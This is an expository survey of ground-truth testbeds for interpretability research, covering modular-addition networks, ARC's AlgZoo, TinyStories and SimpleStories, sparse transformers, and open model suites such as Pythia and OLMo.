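An ordinary clock can illustrate this with 8 + 6, using 12 in place of 113 and k = 1, so that each hour is 30°. The number 8 becomes 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 becomes 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). The identities give a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the coordinates of 60°, or 2 o'clock, which matches the remainder when 14 is divided by 12.

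The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87. Adding a second frequency widens the gap. With k = 5, each hour is 150°, so 2 still scores 1 while 1 and 3 score −0.87. The two scores add up to 2 for the correct answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other number. With 113 numbers the gap is even smaller, and a single frequency would give the runner-up a score of 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

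The best evidence for this account came from changing the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. The researchers also replaced the activations of 433 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which increased the loss by only 3%.

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could track the circuit through training by measuring how well the network did at each stage with only those frequencies and without them. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on the test pairs hardly changed. Test performance jumped afterwards, as weight decay removed what the network had memorized. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar constraint did not grok. The team could not predict when the jump would come. They noted that the analysis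 had taken a lot of manual work and that its measures applied only to this task.

### Disagreement about the algorithm

This was one of the most complete explanations of a trained network at the time, but other researchers soon found that it didn't cover every network trained on the task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and appeared to add angles, which they called the clock algorithm. The other had fixed attention, and they concluded that it used a different method, the pizza algorithm.

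The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The line from the centre through this midpoint depends only on the sum, so it identifies the answer. But the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the difference between a and b. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums differ. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, since pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the fixed-attention network with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three.

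Neither account explained how the neurons turned their inputs into the required outputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found an answer for networks of the pizza type. Each neuron responds most strongly at its own angle, set by a phase φ, and the phase of its output weights is 2φ. With s = w(a + b)/2, the relevant identity is

∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

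where the integral runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is the clock score again, up to a constant. A network has only finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral as a sum of thin rectangles, one for each neuron. Yip and colleagues used this to prove limits on the neurons' error without trying every input, and found the same pattern in another 150 transformers.

The distinction between the clock and pizza algorithms is disputed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock algorithm does not arise naturally in practice. They grouped the neurons by frequency and examined the inputs to each group as a whole. In both kinds of transformer, these inputs formed a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The networks they examined included a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released.

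*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) complicates this conclusion. It applies Zhong and colleagues' measure of how little the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs. Their clock network scored 0.85 and their pizza network 0.17, while a new set of networks, trained on addition modulo 31, all scored between 0.976 and 0.990. The measure uses only the outputs, so these new networks may still form a disc at an earlier stage. But if all networks used the pizza algorithm, its characteristic dependence on the difference should be easier to find.

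The disagreement is partly about how much detail a description should include. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe all these networks as using one general strategy. Neurons of each frequency narrow the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network picks the number that fits all the sets. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. At this level of description, the clock and the pizza are two versions of the same strategy. McCracken and colleagues also recount that other researchers had extended the clock account to networks that learned to combine permutations, but a later team reverse-engineered networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

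Researchers have also studied why training arrives at these solutions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed a simpler network with no attention. They proved that different frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that the neuron's random starting weights determine which one dominates. Each trained neuron gives a noisy signal for the answer, and the noise cancels when enough neurons are combined. Later that year, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) maintained that earlier work had still not fully explained why training produces sines and cosines at all.

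Nearly four years after the first explanation, researchers broadly agree about the frequencies but not about every step between input and output. Nanda and colleagues' interventions were unusually thorough, but they did not explain how the neurons work. A researcher testing a new interpretability method on modular addition therefore has a well-studied network to compare it with, but no complete explanation to check the results against.

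Evidence is mixed on whether the algorithm carries over to language models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. The model uses the same addition mechanism to compute ordinary sums, to find the month six months after August and to find the day five days after Wednesday. This supports the idea that networks learn compact, reusable circuits for arithmetic. But the mechanism works in base 10 rather than using a separate circle for the twelve months or the seven days. Researchers could not have learned this from a network trained only on addition modulo 113.

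### Networks built around a known mechanism

Researchers can know a network's mechanism more reliably if they build it in themselves. Tracr, a compiler that researchers at DeepMind released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and blocks of neurons can do.

Suppose the program has to compute what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. A block of neurons marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0. An attention head then averages these marks up to the current position. For the input "x a c x", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler gives each variable in the program its own directions in the residual stream, so the researcher knows where every intermediate result is and which component computes it, and can easily tell if an interpretability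 method identifies the wrong attention head.

Compiled transformers differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and, by default, their variables don't overlap. A method that can't handle superposition could therefore still pass a test on them. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers released in 2024, tries to make the test more realistic by training the networks while forcing them to follow a chosen circuit.

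To train the network, the researchers first run the intended program on two inputs, replace one variable's value in the first run with its value from the second, and record the new output. They then make the corresponding swap in the network's activations and train it to produce the same output. They also train it so that swapping activations outside the intended circuit doesn't affect its output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary trained network, but the researchers still know which components matter. This training could introduce its own peculiarities, so success on InterpBench doesn't guarantee success on a network trained without these constraints.

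TinySQL, a synthetic dataset from 2025, brings this work closer to natural language. It pairs requests in English with the correct queries in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. The queries range from very simple to fairly complex, and the accompanying models have between 33 million and one billion parameters. A program generated the data, so the correct output is known, but as with modular addition, researchers still have to work out how the models produce it.

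### AlgZoo

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, released a set of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters each. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents them as test cases for anyone trying to understand neural networks completely. The largest network that ARC considers more or less fully understood has 32 parameters.

ARC has an unusually strict definition of understanding. An explanation of a network must be a mechanistic estimate of its loss or, in the worked examples, its accuracy, and the estimate must be deduced from the weights. The usual alternative is to sample, which means running the network on many random inputs and counting the mistakes, but this gives an accurate figure without explaining the network's behavior.

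ARC judges an estimate in two ways. The practical test is whether it is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. The test of full understanding measures surprise in bits. The total rises when the explanation relies on a fact about the weights that could easily have been otherwise, such as the sign of a particular weight, and when part of the network's performance remains unexplained. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. This rules out explanations that merely list everything the network does.

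The main examples are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and update a few neurons at each step. Their task is to find the position of the second-largest number. With two numbers this simply means finding the smaller one, and a network with two neurons and ten parameters does it with about one error in 13,000. ARC also wrote down an exact version by hand. Its two neurons finish with the values

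ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁),

where x₀ is the first number and x₁ the second. Only one of these can be positive, and which one it is shows which number is smaller.

The trained network approximates this solution. Its output is linear within each of six regions, and ARC checked each region separately. The network is always right in four of them. In each of the other two, two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2¹¹, which very slightly tilts the boundary between the two answers and accounts for the error rate. The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons in the four accurate regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection in training, and counts the network as fully understood.

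Checking every region does not scale because the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. For the network with three numbers and 32 parameters, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The result roughly matched sampling, but ARC was less sure that it amounted to full understanding.

The next network has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3% accurate. ARC found that one neuron approximately stores the largest number up to the step before last, and that another stores how much the most recent step raised this maximum. Others store the maximum with one particular number left out. Using such features, ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that was 99% accurate. But ARC had explained only 5 of the trained network's 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have denser connections. It had also not accounted for the errors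 in its approximations, which matter more for the more complex neurons. It therefore had no adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy, and challenged readers to find a method that matched sampling.

Some readers of the post tried. One described four of the neurons with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula fitted their activations closely (R² = 0.992), but the reader only partly understood how the weights produced them. Another, Martin Keane, found that accuracy rose to 100% when he set all the inputs except the largest two to zero, and that removing almost any neuron greatly reduced it. He also found that the activations follow a spiral over time. The output weights convert this spiral into a position, with a smaller correction for whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.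 Another commenter thought Keane was getting close, but asked him to derive the relevant correlations from the weights instead of observing them, and to turn the argument into an estimate of accuracy. Keane then worked out which neurons were active at each step. With that pattern fixed, the network is linear, so he could combine the remaining steps into a single matrix, although he needed a different matrix for each pair of positions the two largest numbers could occupy.

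ARC has since turned to the easier problem of estimating the average outputs of untrained networks with random weights. In 2026 it announced a contest for this, with at least $100,000 in prizes. ARC calls good methods for trained networks "challenging, even for tiny models", so it hopes to start with random weights and then adapt the methods to each step of training. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* had already reported estimates that beat sampling on wide random networks, but the methods break down as the networks get deeper.

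### Why a cheaper network would not help

ARC's standard is arguably too high. Most interpretability researchers would be satisfied with much less than a deductive estimate of accuracy, and there has been more success by looser standards. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents an automated method that converts trained recurrent networks into Python programs, and it solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. The size of a network is also a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. The modular addition network is about 500 times as large as ARC's 432-parameter network but much better understood, because its circles and repeated frequencies allow one explanation to cover hundreds of neurons.

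But on either standard, researchers lack time and good methods, not compute. They can download the AlgZoo networks and run them on any laptop, and Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* supplies a new small trained network in most months for anyone to reverse-engineer. Language models may save researchers time, and ARC encourages contestants to use them. That would replace some labour with spending on compute, but the spending would be on analysing the network, so a network that is cheaper to train would not reduce it.

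An image classifier could not use meaningfully less compute than these networks, and it would usually be harder to check. Even logistic regression on handwritten digits has 7,850 parameters, and no formula defines which images show a 7, so a researcher cannot compare what the network computes with an exact rule. Even when an exact rule generates the labels, the network may not have learned it. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* describes two puzzles, one with an image network and one with a transformer, in which solvers had to recover both the rule used to label the training data and the network's mechanism. For the transformer, they found the mechanism but not the rule, which they argued the network had never learned.

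Image classifiers learn a wider variety of features than networks trained on algorithmic tasks. The modular addition network performs one calculation, mostly with one circuit, while InceptionV1 has thousands of neurons for textures, shapes and objects that nobody specified in advance. Networks trained on arithmetic or sorting lack such features, so they can't be used to test methods for finding unknown features in natural data.

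## Language models trained on simple stories

Researchers can train a small model to write well by keeping the training text in natural language but simplifying its subject matter. A one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text does not write well.

In 2023, language models with about 125 million parameters, such as GPT-2 Small, could rarely continue a story coherently for more than a few words. Eldan and Li (2023) asked in *TinyStories* whether English was too complex for models of this size or the training text covered too much. A model trained on Wikipedia, for example, has to learn a vast number of facts as well as grammar.

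"TinyStories" introduced a collection of short stories that use only words a three- or four-year-old would understand. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote each story from a prompt that required a verb, a noun and an adjective, picked at random from a list of about 1,500 such words. The prompts also asked for random features such as a plot twist or a bad ending. Given "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house until a thunderstorm brings down the roof. Without such random requirements, the models tend to keep writing much the same story.

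Most of the models that Eldan and Li trained on these stories had between 1 and 35 million parameters and one to eight layers. None of these took more than 30 hours to train on a single V100 graphics processor. Each model wrote ten endings to each of about 50 story openings, and GPT-4 marked them out of ten. In the table, width is the length of the vector that represents each token.

| Model | Grammar | Consistency with the opening |
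|---|---|---|
| Width 64, 8 layers | 6.14 | 4.45 |
| Width 128, 8 layers | 7.23 | 7.10 |
| Width 256, 8 layers | 7.72 | 8.02 |
| Width 768, 1 layer | 7.35 | 7.25 |
| Width 768, 8 layers | 8.62 | 9.34 |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) | 6.43 | 6.04 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 |

The comparison with GPT-2 is not quite fair, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on general web text and the test consisted of children's stories. But the scores show that fluent English on a narrow range of subjects needs only a few million parameters. Greater width seemed to help models get facts right, while greater depth seemed to help them keep track of the story. In one test, a girl's mother won't let her have a dog, and the model has to say what she asks for instead. A model with 2.5 million parameters had her ask her mother for a dog again, while one with 33 million had her ask her father for a cat.

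### SimpleStories

The TinyStories collection is repetitive, and 59% of its stories contain the phrase "once upon a time". Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues also found duplicates, garbled characters and some graphic violence (*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, 2025). They used GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, to write a replacement with about two million stories each in English and Japanese.

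Each prompt sets a theme (such as responsibility), a topic (secret societies), a style (lyric writing) and a narrative feature (inner monologue). Half the stories must also use a particular grammatical feature, and a third must sound like a particular kind of author, such as a pedant or someone evil. Language models often begin stories the same way, so the prompt also specifies the first word's part of speech and initial letter. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in only 7.5% of the stories.

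These settings also serve as labels. A researcher can pick out all the stories about deception or long-term thinking, themes that Finke and colleagues included with alignment research in mind. But the labels record what the prompt specified, which the story doesn't always contain. When GPT-4o-mini read a story and chose from the full list of options, it identified the right topic 49% of the time, the right theme 22.5% and the right style 14.5%. These rates are better than chance, and more careful prompting might raise them, but the labels are much weaker ground truth than a toy model's feature list.

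Finke and colleagues trained five models with 1.25 to 35 million parameters, each in 12 hours or less on one A100. A language model scored these models' stories higher overall than those of the TinyStories model with a nominal 33 million parameters. That model has 68 million parameters counting its embedding table, which holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary.

They present this as an improvement in sample efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from a given amount of text, but a large part of it came from the vocabulary. Their models use 4,096 tokens, chosen to suit the stories, instead of the 50,257 in GPT-2's vocabulary. When they trained their largest model with GPT-2's vocabulary, its coherence score was 26.7 points lower on a 100-point scale. They also trained a model on TinyStories using GPT-2's vocabulary and the architecture of Llama, Meta's family of open language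 models. It did better than the original TinyStories model but scored below their largest model on every measure. They acknowledge that designing a vocabulary for TinyStories would have helped separate the effect of the vocabulary from that of the stories.

The evidence on interpretability comes from two one-layer models, one trained on each collection. Finke and colleagues used a kind of neuron that let them calculate, directly from the weights, how strongly each token promotes every other token as the next one. In the TinyStories model, the strongest link ran from the start of the text to "once", and garbled characters accounted for 6–10% of the most extreme links. In the SimpleStories model, the strongest links mostly joined pieces of a single word, such as "pumpk" and "ins". Repetitive text therefore leaves visible clutter in the weights. These results do not show whether researchers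 find the cleaner model easier to understand, and Finke and colleagues concede that no measurement can replace researchers' own judgement of this.

"Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories" claims to reduce the number of parameters needed for grammatical text, based on its smallest model, which has four layers, a width of 128 and 1.25 million parameters. The paper doesn't test anything smaller, so it doesn't establish a lower limit. A small vocabulary is essential at this size. The model's embedding table takes up about half a million parameters, but would need 6.4 million with GPT-2's vocabulary.

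### The Sparse Transformer

Small story models write fluent text, but researchers still have to discover their features, as in any other language model. In October 2026, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, introduced a story model whose neurons are meant to serve as the features. It has five layers and a width of 256. In each block of neurons, only the K most active neurons affect the output:

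y = V TopK(ReLU(Ux)).

Here x is the block's input and y is what the block adds to the residual stream. Row i of U determines which inputs activate neuron i. Column i of V, written vᵢ, is the vector that neuron i contributes when active. TopK sets all but the K largest activations to zero, so y is a sum of at most K of these vectors. If the block has many neurons and K is small, each neuron has to specialize.

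Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions on TinyStories, combining seven block sizes with five settings of K, one of which imposed no limit. They released all of them, with checkpoints from every tenth of training. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which eight are active on any token. They avoided the largest size, with 16,384 neurons per layer, because at K = 8 almost 23% of its neurons were never or almost never active.

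Because of the limit on active neurons, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as an ordinary, or dense, version, which reached the same loss with 1,024. But a formula fitted to all 35 models suggests that reducing K from 64 to 8 requires blocks only about 2.3 times as large to keep the loss constant.

To measure how understandable the neurons are, Korznikov and colleagues picked 100 at random. GPT-4o-mini read the passages that activated each neuron most strongly and wrote a description. Using only this description, it then judged which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. The score is the proportion of correct answers, and guessing would give 0.5 because half of the passages activated the neuron. The Sparse Transformer scored 0.866, against 0.605 for the dense model of equal loss and 0.667 for a dense model with equally large blocks. The improvement therefore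 comes mainly from limiting activity rather than having more neurons. The test favoured passages with strong activations, so it is less informative about what weak activations mean.

### The "eat" circuit

Korznikov and colleagues then looked for circuits, starting with the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". The model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. They ranked the neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small group that could reproduce it, using two measures:

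F = P(eat, only the circuit's neurons active) / P(eat, full model)

C = P(eat, the circuit's neurons removed) / P(eat, full model)

Faithfulness (F) should be close to 1. Completeness (C) should be close to 0, because removing a complete circuit should destroy the prediction.

A circuit of eleven neurons was enough to predict a verb about eating when a hungry character is looking for something to do. Some neurons in the first layer respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others, in the first two layers, respond to a character's hunger and to the presence of a named character. Neurons in the last three layers carry forward the information that a verb should come next and raise the probability of "eat".

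With only these neurons active, the probability of "eat" was about 0.94. Without them it fell to about 0.2, while removing 11 random neurons made almost no difference. When Korznikov and colleagues forced the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely, as one would expect from their explanation.

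They repeated the search on 15 more prompts, with a limit of 50 neurons. In all but one of the 16 cases, they reached a faithfulness of 0.95, using 3 to 49 neurons with a median of 12. The model has about 41,000 neurons, but at most 40 are active on any one token, so this result is less remarkable than it sounds. The circuits also leave out the attention layers, which have to bring the information about Jack's hunger to the end of the sentence.

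Some of the circuits are clearly incomplete. For a sentence about a girl who brushes her hair and looks in the mirror, three neurons could reproduce the prediction of "mirror", but removing them left the word with 90% of its original probability. Other neurons must be able to produce the same prediction, so the three-neuron circuit is at best one of several explanations.

### Checking methods against known neurons

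Researchers mainly use the Sparse Transformer to test methods for finding features. Korznikov and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder with a transcoder. Both have a large dictionary and use only a few entries at a time. The autoencoder reconstructs a block's output from that same output, while the transcoder predicts it from the block's input and so has to approximate the block's computation.

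They gave each method 8,192 dictionary entries and allowed eight to be active at once, exactly matching the third layer's block of neurons. For every true vector vᵢ, they found the most similar learned direction rⱼ and averaged the similarities:

score = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(vᵢ, rⱼ),

where N is the number of neurons. Perfect recovery would score 1, and random directions would score about 0.24. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the autoencoder 0.465. The transcoder remained ahead when the researchers changed the number of active entries or the rule for choosing them.

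The autoencoder's poor result is more informative than the transcoder's success. The autoencoder's central assumption, that each output is a sum of a few fixed directions, was exactly true here, and the autoencoder had the right number of entries, but it usually found directions that were not very close to the real ones. The transcoder's success is harder to interpret because a transcoder has almost the same structure as the block it was imitating. It may do less well on a dense model, whose blocks lack that structure.

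It is also debatable whether the neurons' vectors are the true features. In any transformer, the output of a block of neurons is a sum of known vectors, one for each active neuron, yet researchers don't usually call an ordinary model's neurons its true features. The argument for doing so here is that the neurons are few and understandable, which the score of 0.866 supports but doesn't prove. If two neurons always fired together, an autoencoder that combined them into one direction might describe the model well but would score lower on this test.

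Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to study how polysemantic neurons arise. They trained a dense block of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse block of 8,192. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts after "own", verbs after "they", and expressions of time after "upon". *Toy Models of Superposition* had described this kind of compression with invented features, and this experiment showed it with features that a network had learned from text. But the dense block learned by copying a sparse one, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces polysemantic neurons in the same way.

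### Weight-sparse transformers

In the Sparse Transformer, few neurons are active at once, but each can still read from every coordinate of the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier tried limiting the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A mild limit on activations, which left about a quarter of them nonzero, also helped.

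Researchers devised 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit in the model that could perform each one, holding every other part at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training text.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this uses two neurons and one attention head. One neuron responds to either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines which mark the model predicts. The circuit has only nine connections, so a person can follow all of it. The 11-neuron "eat" circuit is harder to follow because its neurons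 have dense connections.

These models lose much more capability than the Sparse Transformer does. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but worsens the predictions. Larger models improve both, but the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. Most of what the models compute remains unexplained, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

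*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated on SimpleStories the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, clearly on two of three tasks and less consistently on the third. It then tested the circuit search on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned the task. The circuits found for real tasks may therefore also misrepresent how the model performs them.

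This happened in another of Drori's tests, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. In the examples used for the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by using the second name and picking the pronoun for the opposite gender. He ran the search 100 times. When both people had the same gender, many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability, while the full model gave it 0.81 on average.

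The Sparse Transformer's circuits may have the same problem. Drori found that setting the excluded parts to zero, as Korznikov and colleagues did, usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before using it, which amplifies whatever remains when most of the network is missing. Preventing this amplification made Drori's circuits much larger. However, nearly all of the Sparse Transformer's neurons are normally zero, and the completeness test at least reveals circuits like the one for "mirror".

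Drori's results concern the search for circuits, and he notes that they are not evidence against training with sparse weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by examining one weight at a time. They deleted a weight, collected the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They counted a rule as reliable if it accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text and applied to no more than half of all tokens. They found reliable rules for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% of those from a sparse SimpleStories model, compared with 1.5% for its dense counterpart. This supports the claim that sparse weights are easier to understand, though most of the nonzero weights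 have no reliable rule.

### Resemblance to ordinary models

A model built to be understood may work differently from one built only to predict text, but there is some evidence that weight-sparse models resemble dense ones. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models predict many of the same tokens poorly, with about as much overlap as between two dense models trained from different random seeds. Their explanation of how a sparse model counts nested brackets also implied that it would make mistakes on very long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability.

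Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model switched to the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. They call this work preliminary. Because the translation was part of the training, the results don't show that separately trained models use the same circuits.

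Korznikov and colleagues offer no comparable evidence for the Sparse Transformer. Until someone does, researchers learn more when a method fails on it than when it succeeds, as with toy models.

The model's range is also narrow. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that its neurons represent surface grammar, characters' states and simple storytelling conventions, such as the moral at the end. A model of this size trained on these stories cannot represent abstract reasoning, knowledge of the world or dependencies across long texts. SimpleStories has more varied themes, including betrayal and scheming, but a model's ability to write about scheming does not mean that it schemes.

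### Known units in image models

No image classifier appears to offer a comparable set of known units. The handwritten curve detectors in InceptionV1 come closest, but they replace only one family of neurons. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes tests on synthetic images whose contents are known in advance, and notes that complex images lack such ground truth. Even with this ground truth, researchers know what is in the image but not which units inside the network represent it.

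Making an image model sparse does not automatically make it easier to understand, either. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and retrained the rest. For each of 100 classes, Zhang then looked for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could reproduce the model's decisions about that class. These circuits averaged about 11,000 nodes, or 15% of the total, in the original model and were slightly larger in the pruned models. Zhang also limited the rescaling effect that Drori had noticed, and found that the pruned circuits would otherwise have looked smaller than they were.

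Sparse training might still work for images, since Zhang pruned a finished model, whereas Gao and colleagues trained theirs to be sparse. A researcher could also put the Sparse Transformer's limit on active neurons into a vision transformer, but would then have to show that the neurons were understandable, as Korznikov and colleagues have done for an English-language model.

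## Openly released model suites

Most researchers could train a small language model on simple stories, but few could afford to train one with billions of parameters on ordinary text. If someone else has released such a model, researchers pay only to run and analyse it, so their main constraint is whether a suitable model is available to download.

Researchers can use a model's final weights to study what it has learned, but not when it learned it, from which text, or whether another training run would have had the same result. Some developers therefore release model suites with several sizes, seeds or checkpoints, and sometimes the training data.

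### Pythia

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pythia suite in 2023 for this kind of research. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) explain in *Pythia* that no earlier suite combined public training data, a known and consistent training order, frequent checkpoints and a wide range of sizes. Of the suites they compared, GPT-Neo came closest on checkpoints, with 30 per model. OPT had two.

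Pythia models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy of it without near-duplicate documents, which makes 16 models. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and models trained on the same version of the data received it in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. The team also released software that reconstructs the exact text used at each step.

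Earlier research had found that language models answer questions about a fact more accurately if the relevant terms are common in the training data. Biderman and colleagues used their checkpoints to find when this relationship appears during training. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, it emerged after about 65,000 steps, or 45% of the way through. It was absent from earlier checkpoints and largely absent from smaller models. With only the final weights, researchers could have found the relationship but not when it emerged, and with only the smallest models, they would probably have missed it.

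Another study relied on the known data order to test whether a passage's place in the training sequence affects how likely a model is to memorize it. The team found no effect. Memorized passages were spread through training almost as a Poisson process, so the number in any stretch of N passages varied randomly around λN, with the same rate λ throughout.

Researchers can also use checkpoints to change training without starting again. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of training from earlier checkpoints, with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced gender bias on a targeted test. The shorter run needed about 21 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for full training. Resuming from a later checkpoint doesn't help with methods that have to act from the first step.

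Running the models still takes compute and storage. At two bytes per weight, all 154 checkpoints of the smallest model take up about 22 gigabytes, and those of the largest take up about 3.7 terabytes. Researchers often use only some of the checkpoints. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, used 34 checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and 32 of a newer model, and did no training.

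### Repeated training runs

The original suite has only one run for each size and version of the data, so a researcher can't tell whether a surprising result comes from the model's size or from chance. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten seeds per size. The seed determines the starting weights and how the text is divided into batches. The 45 new runs come with about 7,000 checkpoints.

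Average accuracy was similar across seeds, but individual answers were less consistent. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e),

where a is the proportion of matching answers and e is the proportion expected by chance. On two multiple-choice tests, κ settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as for random guesses between four options, this means that two runs give the same answer about 63% of the time. A researcher who explains why one Pythia model gives a particular answer may therefore be explaining an accident of its seed.

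The timing of learning was more stable, with models of every size starting to answer better than chance at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues had seen induction heads form in their models at about the same point, so the result also supports using small models to study when basic abilities appear.

Van der Wal and colleagues found two unusual runs, both at 410 million parameters. Their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size, and their loss had jumped suddenly during training. These runs show that a single run can mislead, but two cases are too few to establish how often this happens. The team stopped at 410 million parameters because it lacked the compute for larger models.

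### Fully open models

Researchers still use Pythia. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) compares its models with GPT-2 and two generations of OLMo, a series from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). But Pythia is well behind current language models. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU and can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time.

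The OLMo models are much more capable and fully open, meaning that Ai2 releases the training data, code and checkpoints as well as the final weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, including some that reason step by step before answering. The larger reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour.

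Public training data also makes some experiments easier to interpret. Many researchers study reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, by starting from a model whose training data is secret. If its scores rise, they can't rule out that the test questions were already in that data. In some experiments, meaningless rewards worked as well as correct ones, possibly for this reason. Ettinger and colleagues therefore released a set of reinforcement-learning models and data, after removing material that overlapped with the earlier training text.

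Even the 7-billion-parameter version is large for a testbed, and Ai2 says that researchers had asked for smaller models. On 30 November 2026 it released Olmicro, an explicit successor to Pythia with five fully open models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The release includes 1,707 checkpoints, training logs and shorter experiments that compare architectures. The models accept up to 64,000 tokens. A trend fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest one's average test score to within 0.3 points, which is encouraging for small-scale experiments.

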